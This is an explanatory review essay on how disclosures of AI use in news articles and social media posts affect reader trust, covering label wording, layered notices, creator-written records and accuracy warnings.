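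Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour concise notices. This is reasonable advice for publishers who want to keep readers' trust, but a one-line notice may preserve that trust partly because it gives readers little to react to.

### Which words and which tasks

A single word can change how readers judge an article. Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026), in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, showed 415 Americans a short fashion story labeled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". A footnote explained all three terms. On a scale from 1 to 7, the story's credibility averaged 5.03 with "influenced", 4.41 with "assisted" and 3.85 with "generated". The label had no significant effect on the credibility of the publisher, which was either Reuters or a marketing blog.

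Merle and colleagues stress that the label must match what AI did, so newspapers shouldn't write "influenced" on everything. The three words describe different amounts of human control, and readers may have been judging the process described rather than the words themselves. "Influenced" is also the vaguest of the three. Without the footnote, a reader might not know whether a chatbot suggested a headline or wrote half the story. The experiment had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether "influenced" reduces credibility at all.

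Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people who knew more about AI did not react very differently to the labels, which surprised the researchers.

*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) found no such effect of wording in its preliminary results from 997 participants. Bylines that credited AI alone or AI and a human together did not significantly change an article's credibility compared with a human byline. Credibility did fall when AI use was concealed and participants learned of it only later. The results may differ because readers can easily skip a byline, whereas Merle and colleagues excluded people who could not recall which label they had seen.

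*Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) compared disclosures that AI was used for specific tasks, in a conjoint experiment with 683 people. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe something by several features and vary all of them at random. A participant might rate an article on politics from a national newspaper that used AI for translation, then one on sport from a local newspaper that used no AI. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of one by averaging over the others. If articles with AI translation averaged 4.6 and articles without AI averaged 4.8, the estimated effect of disclosing AI translation would be a drop of 0.2 points.

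Every task-specific disclosure made the news seem less trustworthy, some more than others. Naming a minor task may therefore reduce the loss of trust but probably won't prevent it. This evidence is stronger than the result for 16 people who saw a one-line notice, because the sample is much larger and the design compares many disclosures. However, people who rate one combination after another may focus more on the AI than newspaper readers do.

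The effects also depended on readers' politics and their knowledge of AI in journalism, and Mattis and colleagues identified five groups with distinct preferences. The preprint, *Feeling iffy about generative AI* (2025), also lists attitudes towards AI as a factor. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, a Trusting News report on disclosures in real stories from ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, also found that many people bring their existing worries about AI to the news. No single wording is likely to satisfy all these readers.

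### What creators disclose and what viewers need

A longer disclosure gives its author more choice about what to emphasise. The November 2026 study *Unspectacular Feed* tested this with a prototype social media feed based on "crediting". When creators upload a picture, they select the AI techniques they used from a list and can add the purpose, the original picture, the prompts and a drawing of the regions that AI changed. Viewers can open this record from a label on the post and see how often the creator has disclosed AI use before.

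Fifteen creators each uploaded three pictures about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and chose what text to display over the altered part of each picture. They showed only the purpose in 33 of the 45 posts and only the technique in two.

The reason for using AI is useful context. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to generated news images when the stated reason was to protect privacy than when it was to save money. But a viewer who wants to know whether a scene looked like the picture needs to know what changed. One creator recorded that AI had removed excavators from a picture but did not mention that it had also changed the colours. The reason is also harder to check than an alteration, which anyone with the original can see.

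Creators and viewers wanted different things from the record. Eleven of the 15 creators thought the effort of disclosing would add credibility. The 15 viewers in the second part of the study often used the disclosure to decide what not to believe. In 26 of 135 evaluations, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust that the picture was authentic, which is a good outcome for a generated picture of a world leader. In earlier interviews for the same project, one creator regarded prompts as private creative work, while a viewer wanted to read them to see what the creator had intended.

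More fields also allowed more mistakes, and a detailed record can look transparent even when it is wrong. One creator selected "audio cleanup" for three still images. The researchers supplied no original and no link to a chatbot conversation for a picture of a radar installation, but nine creators attached an image and three added links, all of which belonged to other tasks. The error rate might be lower in practice, since these creators were describing pictures that somebody else had made.

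### A short notice with a fuller record

A newspaper can use a layered disclosure, with a short notice on the article and a fuller record that readers can open. Fifteen of the 34 participants in the news experiment suggested something like this, including eight of the 11 who preferred a one-line disclosure.

Suppose the newspaper's first attempt is:

> This article was produced with AI.

Readers may assume that AI did everything, and they can't tell what to doubt or whom to ask about an error. A better notice names the task, the human check and the responsible editor:

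> A chatbot drafted this article from our reporter's notes. She revised the draft and checked the vote against the council's minutes. Clara Weiss is the responsible editor.

The longer notice still takes only a few seconds to read, and it commits the newspaper to a specific claim. A reporter who only skimmed the draft can honestly write that she "reviewed" it, but not that she checked the vote against the minutes.

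A link below the notice could open this record, which has much in common with a usage card:

- **Tool and date:** Claude Fable 5.2, 1 December 2026.
- **AI's part:** The chatbot wrote a 600-word draft from two pages of notes. The reporter rewrote the opening and cut two paragraphs.
- **Checks:** The draft gave the vote as 14 to 9. The minutes give 12 to 11, and the reporter corrected the figure.
- **Not checked:** The estimated repair bill comes from a council press release. We have not seen the engineer's report.
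- **Sources:** Council minutes, the press release and interviews with two councillors.
- **Errors:** How to reach the corrections desk, and a list of corrections since publication.

The entry on what nobody checked is probably the most useful, because sceptical readers can use it to decide where to start checking. It is also the entry publishers will be most tempted to leave out.

The photograph's caption, and not only this record, has to state that AI added the two rows of spectators. Otherwise, a reader who never opened the record would believe that the vote drew a crowd. Anything that would otherwise leave readers with a false belief belongs in the first layer. The European code similarly requires that people be able to recognise a label without clicking.

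Few people will open the second layer, judging by how rarely users interact with Meta's labels. The record may still be worth keeping for a councillor who disputes the story or a reporter from another newspaper, but the short notice has to be enough for everyone else.

Readers say they want more than a bare label. In *Transparency is More Than a Label*, Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 21 people, who wanted a clearly visible statement of AI use beside the author's name and the date, and references to sources. Cools and colleagues argue that a disclosure should inform people and also help them act on what they learn. A reader could use the record above to check the vote or report a mistake.

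Even an accurate record of how AI was used can give readers a misleading impression, depending on its design. *More Human or More AI?* compared a written paragraph, two kinds of timeline and a chatbot that answered questions about how an article was made. In a test with 32 people, the paragraph was the least effective at showing how the journalist and the AI had worked together, and the chatbot offered the most depth. The timeline that showed who did each step made AI's contribution seem larger in articles written mostly by humans, while the timeline organised by editorial stages made mostly AI-written articles seem more human.

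There is little direct evidence on whether layering prevents a loss of trust. The closest test is *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which studied 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, and collected 54 valid questionnaires. Some pupils saw replies from social media accounts labelled "AI social bots". Others could also hover over the label to read that a large language model powered the replies. Compared with no label, the simple label increased pupils' trust in the bots and their desire to interact with them. The label with hover text produced no significant gain over no label, and pupils who saw it trusted the platform less than those who saw only the simple label.

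The groups averaged fewer than 20 pupils each, so this is weak evidence against layering. The hover text also gave pupils nothing they could use to judge a reply. Pupils who spent more time online responded better to the extra explanation, while those who spent less did better with the simple label, which is an argument for letting readers choose.

### Which parts have experimental support?

The kind of evidence varies across the parts of the example notice and record, so the table separates what these studies found from the other reasons to include each part.

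| Part | Experimental evidence | Other reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Credibility depends on how much AI is said to have done | Readers know which faults to look for |
| Sources | Listing them reduced the loss of trust in an experiment that Prajod and colleagues cite | Readers can check the facts themselves |
| Human check | No separate test; trust fell even when the detailed notice mentioned review | Readers learn what somebody verified |
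| Responsible editor | No separate test | Somebody answers for errors |
| Contact for errors | No separate test, though participants liked it | Mistakes are easier to correct |
| Tool and version | No separate test | Others can look for the tool's known faults |

The case for naming an editor and giving a contact for errors is therefore mainly ethical. If the newspaper misquotes a councillor, he should be able to find out who is responsible and whom to contact, whether or not these details make other readers trust the article more. A publisher who included only what raises trust would leave out some of the information people need most when something goes wrong.

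The evidence for naming the task is better, but most of it concerns credibility. Altay and Gilardi's experiment on headlines also supports naming the task, since the label had no detectable effect when its definition limited AI to improving the style or writing a first draft. None of these studies tested whether a detailed disclosure helps readers find mistakes. Researchers could put a wrong vote count in the council story, give everyone access to the minutes, and compare how many people find the error with each notice. A notice that doubled that number would be a success even if it lowered trust.

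### Adding a notice about accuracy

Lin and Zhang (2026) ran the Chinese experiment in which an AI notice made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, they propose adding a second label about accuracy to the one about origin. It would read, "This information has not been independently verified; please interpret with caution". They did not test this label, but suggest it as an idea for future research.

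The proposal addresses a real weakness of their original notice, which left readers to guess whether anybody had checked the facts.

However, a general warning could lower belief in everything by the same amount, without restoring the gap in credibility between correct and false posts. In the experiment, the notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7, so the gap shrank by about 0.9. If the warning then took 0.7 points off every post, the false posts would return to their original credibility, but the correct ones would be about 0.9 points lower than without any notice.

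Other evidence suggests that such a warning could at least reduce sharing. In the Henan study, some pupils saw news pictures with a label that explained how AI had generated them and asked pupils to "carefully discern". They were less willing to share the posts than pupils who saw no label. But half of the posts carried real news and half fake, so a general fall in sharing would not show that pupils had become better at telling them apart. *Unspectacular Feed* also summarises research on misleading posts, in which labels that gave both the origin and a warning discouraged sharing more than labels that gave only the origin. Because that research was on misleading posts, it can't show how the warning would affect accurate ones.

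The second label would be more useful if its wording depended on how the content had been checked. "Our reporter checked the vote against the minutes" and "Nobody has checked this article" give readers different reasons to believe what follows, while "please interpret with caution" could be used in either case. Somebody would have to record which content had been checked, and a platform with millions of posts could do that for only a few.

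Lin and Zhang's warning would also be true of most posts written without AI. If a platform put it only on AI content, readers might assume that somebody had verified the rest. A proper test would therefore include true and false posts by both humans and AI, and measure whether putting the warning on some posts makes people more likely to believe unlabelled rumours.
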